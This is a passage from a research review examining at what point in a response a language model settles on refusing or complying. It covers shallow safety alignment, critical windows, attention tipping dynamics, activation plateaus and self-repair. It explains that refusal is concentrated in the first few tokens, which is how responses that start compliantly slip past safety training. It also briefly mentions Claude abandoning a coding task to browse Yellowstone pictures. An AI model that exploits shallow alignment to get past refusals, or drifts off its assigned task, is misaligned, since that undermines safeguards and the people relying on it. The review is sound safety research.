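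The experimenter therefore also needs to estimate q at successive points along each response. This would show which prefixes lie near q = 1/2, where any basin boundary would be, and how quickly responses leave that region. The experimenter could then disturb responses on either side of q = 1/2 and see which recover.

The probability of a typical refusal opening is a poor substitute for sampling continuations, though it takes less compute to measure. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would begin its response with "I can't". When comparing a request that the model refused with one that it answered, this probability was higher for the refused request only about 76% of the time.

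Sampling 100 continuations from each of ten points in 100 responses takes 100,000 continuations for a single request, and the standard error at each point is still 0.05 where q is one half. Angell and colleagues estimated rare outcomes with fewer samples by using a copy of the model steered towards harmful answers. They weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the steered copy. With 1,000 of these samples, they got about the same estimates as with 10,000 ordinary ones.

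*BRIAR* (2026), a method for training models to reason, saves effort in another way. It samples more continuations from points where the outcomes are still mixed and stops sampling early at points where the first continuations all agree. By default, its points are 160 to 480 tokens apart. Many refusals are shorter than that, so a study of refusal would need points much closer together. None of the repeated-sampling studies of refusal described here estimated q along a response.

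## When during a response is refusal or compliance decided?

Most of the evidence about when a refusal is decided comes from comparing a model before and after safety training to see which tokens the training changed, rather than from tracing q along responses.

### Shallow alignment

In 2024 Qi, Panda and colleagues published *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which compared safety-trained ("aligned") chat models with their base models. At each position in a response, both models read the same prefix s, and the researchers measured how much the next-token probabilities differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

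D(s) = Σ_y p_aligned(y|s) ln[ p_aligned(y|s) / p_base(y|s) ]

The KL divergence between the aligned and base models' next-token probabilities is zero when the two models agree. If there are only two possible tokens, and the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 1.34 nats. Qi and colleagues found large divergences at the first few tokens and much smaller ones afterwards, a pattern they called shallow alignment. It makes a model fragile because a response that gets past its first few tokens without refusing continues much as the base model would have continued it.

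*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. On harmful requests, the divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at late ones. This means that the tokens the aligned model samples are typically six times as likely under that model as under the base model early in the response, and about 1.6 times as likely late in it.

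The word "shallow" describes the change per token, but KL divergence adds up over a response, so five tokens at 1.8 contribute 9, while fifty tokens at 0.5 contribute 25. Much of the late change may have nothing to do with refusal, though. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favoured more than the aligned model did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The decline in per-token change over a response isn't specific to safety either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the effects of alignment training in general faded as responses got longer.

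Divergence also differs from q. If training replaces one stock apology with another, first-token divergence can be large while q stays the same. A small change in the probability of a rare opening can affect q more if that opening nearly always leads to compliance. The measurements therefore show where training changed the model's probabilities, which is only indirect evidence of when a response commits to refusal or compliance.

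### Why training changes the first tokens most

Developers train on whole refusals, so it is not obvious why the effect should be concentrated at the start. Lyu and colleagues trace it to a property of the base model that they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which

p_base(next token of the text | prefix) > 1 − ε

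Once enough of the text is in place, the base model assigns almost all the probability to one way of continuing it. A few words of apology, for example, make the rest of a refusal much easier to predict.

A training step changes the weights in whatever direction makes the training text more likely, and by more if the text's probability responds strongly to the weights. That response has two stages, because the weights affect the scores and the scores affect the probabilities. A matrix called the softmax Jacobian describes the second stage. Its entry A_ij is the rate at which the probability of token j changes with the score of token i:

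A = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where p is the list of next-token probabilities. All the eigenvalues of A lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries is at most its trace, 1 − Σ p_i². If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, the trace is below 1 − (1 − ε)², which is less than 2ε. The size of A, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is therefore below √(2ε). Now suppose the scores change with the weights at a rate of at most C. By the chain rule, the probabilities change with the weights at a rate below C√(2ε). When the base model is nearly certain of a token, almost nothing that training does to the weights will change its probability much.

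As a simpler illustration, if the training token has probability p, raising its score raises its log-probability at the rate 1 − p.

| Probability of the training token | Rate, 1 − p | Lyu and colleagues' bound on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

A surprising first word therefore provides a much stronger training signal than a predictable tenth word. Lyu and colleagues prove this both for training on example refusals and for direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. They extend the result to many training steps. Each step can slightly weaken the base model's certainty at late tokens, but the probabilities there stay close to their original values if the weights don't move too far in total. The theorem assumes that this limited movement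 is enough to teach the model to open with a refusal.

To test whether real models approximately satisfy the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. They measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each successive token. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, well short of certainty. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and describe the result as support for a "soft" version of their assumption.

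At 0.5, however, the bound in the table is 1, and the size of A is below 1 for any probabilities, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the measured level of confidence. The rate 1 − p is still half its maximum there, and a response has many more late tokens than early ones. The mechanism favors the concentration that Qi and colleagues found, but it may account for only part of it.

Neither base model had been through safety training, yet both became more confident in refusals and in harmful responses once these were under way. Ordinary text prediction may therefore explain why a refusal stays a refusal for five sentences. Lyu and colleagues also cite a finding by Qi's team that a base model tends to keep refusing when given the first words of a refusal. This persistence needs no special safety mechanism, and it favours whichever outcome has already begun.

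Token probabilities are hard to interpret here for two reasons. When a token has a probability of 0.5, the other half may go to different wordings of the same refusal or to a switch away from refusing, and only sampling continuations would distinguish the two. Any text also tends to become more predictable as the prefix grows, so harmless responses would be a useful comparison.

Part of the explanation may be simpler. Example refusals begin as refusals, so training on them never shows the model a refusal that follows a compliant opening. This training may therefore leave the model's behaviour after such an opening unchanged, however large the gradients are. Preference optimisation does include harmful responses, but only to make them less likely.

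### The incomplete-learning account

Bach and colleagues also blame weak training signals at late tokens, but they attribute the weakness to position itself. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they have shorter chains of dependency, while the long text before late tokens dilutes their signal. They add that early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the training loss because they influence every later prediction, whereas a late token receives little beyond that from its own term.

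The argument about chain length is doubtful for current language models, because every position passes through the same number of layers and attention connects a late token directly to the first one. The argument about influence is sounder, but the same weights process every position, so there are no separate "early" weights for the extra gradient to train.

Bach and colleagues look for unfinished training by counting the tokens to which the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. On harmful requests they found about 45 at early positions and 35 at late ones, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless requests. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so any two models that differ must have some tokens of this kind, even if training is complete. The counts also come from comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version of Llama 3 8B, so part of the difference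 may come from the change in model generation.

An experiment could test whether the size of a token's gradient depends on its position or on how hard it is to predict. Suppose a training response gives three sentences of neutral background and then refuses. The first word of the refusal comes late but is hard to predict, so it should produce a large gradient if Lyu and colleagues are right and a small one if position matters more. Some training methods successfully teach models to refuse after a bad start, which suggests that late tokens can carry a strong signal.

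### Critical windows

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, start from the finished responses and work backwards. They treat everything a model might write in reply to a request as a mixture of groups. With refusals R and compliant responses C, the probability of a response x is

p(x) = w_R p_R(x) + w_C p_C(x)

The weight w_R is the share of responses that are refusals, which equals q before the first token. Any label divides responses this way, so the approach requires no assumptions about how the model works.

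To locate the decision, an experimenter takes a finished response, deletes its last n tokens, and has the model write a new ending. If the original response was a refusal and n is small, the new version will nearly always be a refusal too. If the experimenter deletes the whole response, the model refuses only as often as it usually does for that request. Li and colleagues use the term "critical window" for the stretch in between where the remaining text stops determining whether the model refuses.

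Their main theorem uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if a single sample always reveals which one it came from. Take a group of responses S inside a larger group G. For example, S could be the refusals that mention a helpline and G all refusals. Delete n tokens from the end of every response, and suppose that two things are true of the prefixes that remain:

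TV(prefixes from S, prefixes from G) ≤ ε

TV(prefixes from G, prefixes from outside G) ≥ 1 − ε²

So the prefixes hardly show any more whether a response came from S in particular, but they still show that it came from G. If the model now writes new endings for the shortened responses from S, the results satisfy

TV(new responses, G) ≤ ε(1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the share of responses outside G divided by the share inside it. In the example, a refusal cut back to its first few words would grow into a typical refusal, with or without a helpline.

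The factor W makes the guarantee weaker for the rarer outcome. For a model that refuses 90% of the time, with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.17 if G is the refusals and 0.74 if G is the compliant responses. A prefix that looks compliant is weaker evidence when compliance is rare, because even a small fraction of the refusals could account for many of the responses that begin that way.

This imbalance also affects what an experimenter would see. In the earlier example with three possible first tokens, where q started at 0.905, truncation and resampling would give these averages:

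| Text kept from the original | Refusals that end as refusals again | Compliant responses that end as compliant again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| First token | 98.0% | 81.4% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% |

The same first token looks decisive for compliant responses but almost irrelevant for refusals. Researchers who truncated only refusals could wrongly conclude that the first token hardly matters.

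Li and colleagues tested the theory with Llama 3.1 8B on five fill-in-the-blank sentences, each with two possible answers, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". In 10,000 resampled responses, the probability of getting the same answers jumped exactly at the opening letters of each answer, where the text first revealed the choice. A single response can therefore have several critical windows. In a reply to a harmful request, an early window might determine whether the model refuses outright, and a later one whether it gives partial or full help.

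They then tested reasoning in three models, using 400 questions from each of seven test sets. They cut each response at several points and generated 100 new continuations from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighbouring points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, these windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. Sharp commitment is therefore common, though far from universal, on tasks that don't involve refusal.

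Responses with critical windows were also less accurate, by as much as 73 percentage points for Llama on easy science questions. Arithmetic may explain part of this gap. If an answer already has a 95% chance when the response begins, that chance can't rise by 50 percentage points unless it first falls. Large jumps therefore occur mostly on questions where the model is unsure, which are also the ones it tends to get wrong.

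Li and colleagues apply the theory to refusal with a simple model that has a safe mode and a harmful mode. The two modes produce the same text up to some position, then diverge within k tokens, after which there is at most an ε probability that a prefix from the harmful mode is one the safe mode could also have produced. In their model of refusal, the split begins at the first token because safe responses always open with some form of refusal, so the critical window is the first k tokens. In their other example, an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone, the split came much later.

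The model also shows why it helps to train on corrections, which are responses that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. Suppose that all of a language model's responses that open harmfully go on to comply, so q is 0 after such an opening. If training on corrections makes half of them turn back, q rises to 0.5, and the opening no longer settles the outcome. Li and colleagues say that this explains why Qi's team succeeded with such training. But it describes the success more than it explains it, because it does not predict whether a model trained on some harmful openings will also recover from others.

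### Competition inside attention

In the accounts so far, a response changes course partway through because of an unusual token. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (PNAS Nexus), propose that a response can also turn from good to bad partway through without one, and they attribute this shift to the model's attention.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in an earlier version for a single attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer. *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) represents the prompt, good content and bad content by vectors A, B and D. The head averages the vectors of all the text so far, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its dot product with the most recent vector. The next piece of text is always the type whose vector has the largest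 dot product with this average, so the process involves no randomness.

In their worked example, A = (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0) and D = (0.866, 0.500), leaving out a third coordinate that is zero for all three. Calculating the averages gives:

| Good phrases so far | Prompt's share of the average | Lead of good over bad | Next phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.143 | Good |
| 1 | 41% | 0.037 | Good |
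| 2 | 26% | 0.009 | Good |
| 3 | 19% | −0.004 | Bad |

The prompt favours good content, because A·B is larger than A·D. The good phrases themselves slightly favour bad content, because B·D (0.710) is larger than B·B (0.672). Each good phrase dilutes the prompt a little more, and after three of them the balance tips. From then on every phrase is bad, since D has a larger dot product with itself than with B. The number of good phrases before the change is

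n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] × exp(B·(A − B))

rounded up to a whole number. Here the formula gives 2.65, hence 3. Everything in it comes from the prompt and the model's training, so the turning point is fixed before the response begins.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) derives three cases from the same rule. The response is bad from the start if the conversation so far has a larger dot product with bad content (D) than with good content (B). If the dot product with B is larger, the response starts well, but it eventually turns bad if B·D exceeds B·B. If B·B is larger, the response stays good, and Johnson and Huo call good content a stable attractor in this case.

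A delayed change requires the bad vector, D, to be longer than the good vector, B. If they were equally long, B·D could not exceed B·B, because among vectors of equal length each has its largest dot product with itself. In the worked example, D has length 1.00 and B has length 0.82. Whether a response turns bad partway through in this model therefore depends on a difference in length that has no obvious connection to whether content is good or bad.

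Johnson and Huo tested the three cases on seven open models with between 124 million and 12 billion parameters. They asked each model three loaded questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", and used sample phrases to locate the good and bad vectors in the second-to-last layer. The rule correctly predicted whether bad content came immediately or after a delay in 19 of 21 cases. The PNAS Nexus paper reports that the rule was correct in 94% of unambiguous cases on six models.

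These are modest tests. The 21 cases are not independent, because they come from asking seven models from only three families the same three questions. The score covers only whether a case was immediate or delayed, not the exact value of n*. The rule also uses the model's state one layer before the output, where much of the next token may already be determined. None of the models had safety training, and the good and bad answers concerned topics like the shape of the Earth, so the experiments did not test refusal or compliance with harmful requests.

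Pythia-12B also gave some evidence about timing within a single token. On the flat-Earth question, the gap between the bad and good dot products slightly favoured the good answer in the first few layers. It then changed sign and grew to 405 times its early size by the last layer. For "What is the capital of France?", the gap grew 25-fold. The early gap was close to zero, which inflates any ratio, and longer vectors in later layers would enlarge the gap even if their directions stayed the same.

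The single-head formula leaves out most of what a language model does. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, now treat it as a limiting case with "massive over-simplifications". In their many-layer version, the response tips when the prompt's share of the state falls below a critical value (21% in the worked example). When they left only attention in GPT-2, its output still tipped into repetition, although the wording changed and the turning point could shift.

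They still replace each head's learned matrices with the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, to get simple formulas. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025) shows why this simplification can matter. One head in GPT-2 favoured the correct token according to the dot products, but its learned output matrix reversed the effect, so the head worked against the model's final answer. The same study found a head whose predictions accounted for about 48% of the variation in GPT-2's output on 20 factual prompts. But GPT-2 has 144 heads, and with so few prompts, the best of that many unrelated predictors would typically account for about a third of the variation by chance.

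### How the predictions differ

| Account | What settles the outcome | When |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive consistency | The opening, which the rest of the text continues | Once the text becomes predictable, usually after a few tokens |
| Incomplete learning | The early tokens, where the training signal is strongest | At the first tokens, because of their position |
| Critical windows | The text that separates refusals from compliant responses | Wherever that text appears |
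| Competition inside attention | The prompt and the model's training | Before the response begins, though the change may appear later |

All four accounts are consistent with a model that reveals its decision in the first few words, so ordinary refusals do little to distinguish them. Responses whose openings don't reveal the decision would be more useful. If a model restates the request before refusing or answering, then according to the theory of critical windows the decision comes after the restatement, unless the wording of the restatement already reveals the outcome. Similarly, when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the decision may come during the reasoning, and the first words of the visible reply would only reflect it. If the incomplete-learning account is right, safety training should be less effective in such models, because the words that determine whether they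 refuse come late.

Responses that begin as refusals and end in compliance could provide further evidence. If a rare token caused the switch, q should be high before that token and low after it. In Johnson and Huo's model, the response was already heading toward compliance, so q should be low from the start, even while every word so far reads as a refusal. An experimenter could sample continuations from a point well before the switch and count how many also end in compliance. The temperature should be low but above zero, since greedy continuations would only repeat the original response.

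The accounts also differ on what a disturbance in the middle of a response should do. Autoregressive consistency is a tendency to extend whatever the current stretch of text has begun, so a compliant sentence placed inside a refusal could turn the response toward compliance, however long the refusal had been. In the attention model, older text keeps its weight, so a long refusal would withstand a larger interruption than a short one. Suppose the good and bad vectors both have length 1 and are at most at right angles to each other, and the prompt is ignored. After a single bad phrase, the next phrase is good again if the number of earlier good phrases is greater than exp(1 − B·D), where B·D is the dot product of the two vectors. This threshold is never more than 2.72, so three earlier good phrases are always enough.

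## Do a model's layers undo disturbances?

The best evidence for an attractor is that a state returns after being disturbed. The simplest place to look for this is within a single forward pass, the run through all the layers that produces the scores for one token. An experimenter disturbs the activations at one layer and compares the rest of the pass with an undisturbed one. Most researchers who have done this used ordinary text to study how models compute in general, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

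An experiment that disturbs a model's activations can have three results that look alike. The gap between the disturbed and undisturbed activations may shrink from layer to layer, which is damping. The next-token scores may hardly change, which means the output is insensitive to the disturbance. Or states from a whole region may approach the same limited set of states and stay near it, which is convergence to an attractor.

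The output can be insensitive to a disturbance without any damping, because a push in a direction that no later layer uses can last to the final layer without affecting the scores. The output can also change despite damping, if other parts of the model use the disturbance before it fades. Damping alone does not produce two attractors. If every layer halved all gaps between states, the gap between a state that leads to refusal and one that leads to compliance would shrink to about a millionth of its size after twenty layers. For two attractors to exist, gaps must shrink within each basin and grow between states on opposite sides of the boundary. In the double well, the states 0.2 and −0.1 start 0.3 apart and end almost 2 apart.

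### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported that small changes to an early activation barely affected GPT-2's later activations or output, but that the effect rose quickly once the changes passed a certain size. An activation plateau is the range in which changes have little effect.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured plateaus by moving gradually from one prompt to another. One of their pairs was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model would continue with "quiet", and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very". Let A and B be the two activations at the last token after the first layer. The experimenters ran the first prompt but replaced A with a mixture of the two, then measured how far the final activation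 moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for all the remaining layers, and α goes from 0 to 1 in 50 steps. For prompts with different meanings, d stayed nearly flat, jumped, and was then nearly flat again. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains large "stable regions" with sharp boundaries.

They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became steeper in the middle as training went on, so training creates the plateaus. The curves were also steeper in larger models. They found similar results in several other families but not in Google's Gemma, although a 2026 study using a different kind of disturbance did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

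When the two prompts had similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in one stable region. If so, the layers do not erase differences within a region. A stable region could still be the basin of an attractor made up of many states, but not of an attractor that is a single point.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They recorded the activation x at each layer and calculated its relative distance from the two reference runs:

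d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

Each further layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary. To find the cause, the researchers held the output of one type of component at its average over all the mixtures. Holding attention constant changed little, but the plateaus disappeared completely when they did the same to the feed-forward networks, the small networks that process each position separately. This rules out one explanation, that attention simply copies the correct information back from earlier, undisturbed positions.

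Shinkle and Heimersheim also describe evenly spaced mixtures moving towards the two reference runs and away from the boundary within a few layers. Two attractors would produce this pattern, but so would a model that moves the reference runs apart, because d is a relative distance. Suppose A and B start 10 units apart, with x on the line between them and 2 units from A, so that d is 0.2. If A and B end up 100 units apart and x is then 5 units from A, d has fallen to 0.05 even though x is farther from A than before. A plateau in d is good evidence that the disturbance matters little compared with the difference between the prompts, but we need the absolute distance between x and A to tell whether the layers have damped it.

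Plateaus seem to be specific to activations that the model produces. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few directions from a large dictionary. Some artificial activations resembled real ones in how sensitive the model was to them, but they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. A model that was insensitive everywhere would not show this difference.

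### Which disturbances break the plateau?

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Researchers commonly assume that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts cannot all be perpendicular. Each active concept produces small false signals along the directions of others. To compute reliably, the layers would have to suppress these and pass on the real signals. They should therefore resist a push in an arbitrary direction more than a push along a single concept's direction.

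Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating activations. To disturb an activation a by an angle α towards a direction d, they replaced it with

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d⊥/‖d⊥‖

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. The length of the activation stays the same, so a larger effect can't come from a longer vector. They made the change at layer 2 and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that both directions could reach on their own.

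They then rotated activations towards mixtures of two directions. The angle φ sets the mixture, with 0° for the first direction alone and 90° for the second. If the two directions break the plateau at α₁ and α₂ on their own, the breaking angle for a mixture satisfies

(sin α(φ) cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α(φ) sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This equation describes a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when p = 2 and bulges outwards towards a rectangle as p grows. If two directions each break the plateau at 30°, then for an even mixture φ is 45° and the equation reduces to sin α = 0.5 × 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

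| Exponent p | Angle at which an even mixture breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 2.4 | 32.0° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| No limit | 45.0° |

At p = 2, only the total size of the push matters. When p is larger, a push that mixes two directions must be larger than a push along either one to have the same effect. The model is therefore especially sensitive to the unmixed directions, as expected if it corrects errors.

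The 33 concept directions were differences between average activations, calculated the same way as the refusal direction. They covered natural languages, programming languages and 14 other contrasts, including refusal. The table gives the fitted exponents for Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept differences | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
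| Directions found by searching for large effects | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The median for concept directions was 2.30. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the layers, the threshold or the measure of distance, or tried five other models from different families. The comparison with randomly paired texts is especially useful because those directions also come from real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel reported in 2024 that pushes towards another real activation had more effect than random pushes, but according to a note added to their report, a better baseline might explain much of the difference.

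The effect is consistent but small, about two degrees in the worked example. It may be larger for the directions the model uses, since a difference of averages only approximates them. In a toy network whose true directions were known, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for those directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them.

If refusal behaves like the other concepts, the layers would suppress random noise but let through a push along the refusal direction, which is where protection matters most. However, the published exponents are averages over many pairs and do not give a value for refusal.

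The exponent also doesn't show that disturbed states return. It describes the shape of the plateau's edge, and the measurements come from a single late layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus might reflect broad basins of attraction instead of error correction. They also suggest that natural activations lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the layers move disturbed activations back to it. An activation could then return to a different point on the surface, which would fit the straight-line curves for similar prompts.

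### Displaced activations

Two experiments followed disturbed activations through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, from *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found the two directions along which the model's activations varied most and laid a grid of points, typically ten by ten, over the plane those directions define. They then moved, or "teleported", the activations for one prompt to each point on the grid and tracked them over the next six layers.

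Recovery depended on the layer at which the activation was displaced. After displacement at layer 0, the trajectories varied widely and often ended far from the undisturbed one. After displacement at layers 7, 15 and 23, they returned more reliably, with less spread and a smaller average error. Results were worst at layer 31, but that is the last of the model's 32 layers, so almost nothing was left to correct the activation. According to the paper's abstract, the attractor-like behaviour occurs in the "lower layers", but these results suggest it occurs in the middle ones.

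A return within this plane is weak evidence of an attractor. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and teleporting set the other 4,094 to fixed average values. Trajectories that came together in the plane could have stayed apart in those other dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts also used only one prompt, HAL 9000's line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The line is a refusal, but the model only processed it as input, so the experiment did not test a decision to refuse.

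The second experiment comes from research on whether models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the activations of one sentence and compared later layers with those of an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two runs rose back towards 1, and the part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

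The output still changed. When the vector was added to one of ten sentences at layer 2, the model could identify that sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 shifted their attention most strongly to the changed sentence. As the original disturbance faded, its effects grew at the last position, where decoding the activation gave the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

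Disturbances could also affect answers to unrelated questions. A strong vector added at layer 0 raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by about 3.2, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 25. The increase was almost the same whether the question was about an injected thought or an unrelated fact, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

Vectors added after about layer 10 did not help the model locate the sentence. Hahami and colleagues attribute this partly to there being too few layers left for the model to turn the signal into an answer. This is more convincing than their other explanation, the decay, because a vector added at layer 20 has fewer layers left to decay in than one added at layer 2. The vector's relative size may also matter. Fernando and Guitchounts found that this model's activations get larger from layer to layer, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller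 disturbance in later layers.

The same growth complicates the evidence for damping, because it can raise cosine similarity even if the disturbance doesn't shrink. If a push of length 6 is perpendicular to an activation of length 10, the cosine similarity between the disturbed and undisturbed activations is 0.86. If the activation then grows to length 100 in the same direction and the push doesn't change, the similarity rises to 0.998. The exponential decay along the added vector is better evidence because growth cannot explain it, but the disturbance could have moved into other directions instead of shrinking.

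### Self-repair

Researchers have also disturbed models by disabling components. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of an attention layer by replacing its output with the output it had produced for other prompts. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For most prompts and layers, the replacement lowered the correct token's score by less than the layer's direct contribution to that score, even though later layers also depend on the layer's output.

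This was partly because a later attention layer made up some of the loss. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, layer 20 increased its contribution after they disabled an earlier layer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading token's score also lowered it less. The Hydra effect is named after the mythical creature that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

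Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for the model Pythia-1B. They define self-repair by

change in score ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head contributes 2.0 to a token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.8, self-repair is 1.2. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes it overcorrected, so removing the head raised the token's score.

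Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. In one, small groups of neurons that normally erase part of a signal erase less of it after the head is removed. The other is the normalisation step before the model computes its scores. This step divides the activation by roughly its own length, so if removing a head shortens the activation from 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by 11%. This raises the token's score without restoring anything the head had supplied.

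More recent results concern backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of one head increased as the model was trained further to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used the same task to search for eight known backup heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. Methods that examined only the intact model ranked a backup above another head 58% to 65% of the time, little better than chance. Comparing the model before and after removing three main heads raised this to 94%. The backups are therefore largely dormant until other heads fail, and measurements of an undisturbed model will miss most of this protection.

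Self-repair makes the output less sensitive to damage, but the evidence for it is mostly changes in one token's score. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the later layer also replaces the other information the disabled layer would have supplied. Disabling a component also changes the model's update rule, as steering at every step does. An attractor is defined by how an unchanged rule moves a displaced state, so even complete self-repair would not show that displaced activations return.

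### Saddles and growing disturbances

The most direct search for attractors found few of them. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, treated the direction u of a token's activation as the state and ignored its length. They approximated one layer's effect on it by

g(u) = P_u (Vu + Φ(u))

where V is a matrix that stands in for attention, Φ is the feed-forward network, and P_u removes the part of the update that would only lengthen or shorten the activation. Where g is zero, the direction stops changing. Such a direction is attracting if all small displacements shrink, repelling if they all grow, and a saddle if some shrink and others grow.

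They searched GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models. Of 111 candidate directions, 91 were saddle-like, 11 repelling and only 9 attracting. A separate comparison gave these counts:

| Part of the layer | Attracting | Saddle-like | Repelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 15 | 73 | 12 |
| Feed-forward only | 8 | 118 | 14 |
| Both | 8 | 116 | 16 |

Mudarisov and colleagues conclude that feed-forward networks mostly move activations along instead of creating stable resting places. They also found that attention tends to pull the directions of different tokens together and that feed-forward networks often spread them out again. These results seem to conflict with the finding that feed-forward networks cause plateaus. But a feed-forward network could both cause plateaus and spread directions apart if it reduced small differences within a region and enlarged differences between regions.

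The counts are weaker evidence against attractors than they appear, because saddles normally outnumber attractors in systems with many dimensions. For example, a double well has three fixed points, so six independent copies together have 3⁶, or 729. Of these, 64 are attractors, one is repelling, and the other 664, or 91%, are saddles, yet almost every starting state ends at an attractor. A GPT-2 activation has 768 dimensions, so its direction can be displaced in 767 independent ways. A direction counts as a saddle even if displacements shrink in 766 of these ways and grow in one.

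Measuring how activations move is a better test. Mudarisov and colleagues reconstructed this motion in a few dimensions and found that inward and outward movement were nearly balanced, and that many local patterns combined growth with rotation. This is clearer evidence against simple convergence, at least in the dimensions they sampled.

Their method also has limits that affect both findings. The candidates are only approximate zeros, and Mudarisov and colleagues warn against reading the labels as proof of stability. The formula leaves out the influence of other tokens and treats each layer as if it could repeat forever. All four models are small, and none had safety training.

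Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how very small disturbances change in three larger models. For a small enough disturbance δ, a layer acts like multiplication by a matrix called the Jacobian:

δ(l+1) ≈ J_l δ(l)

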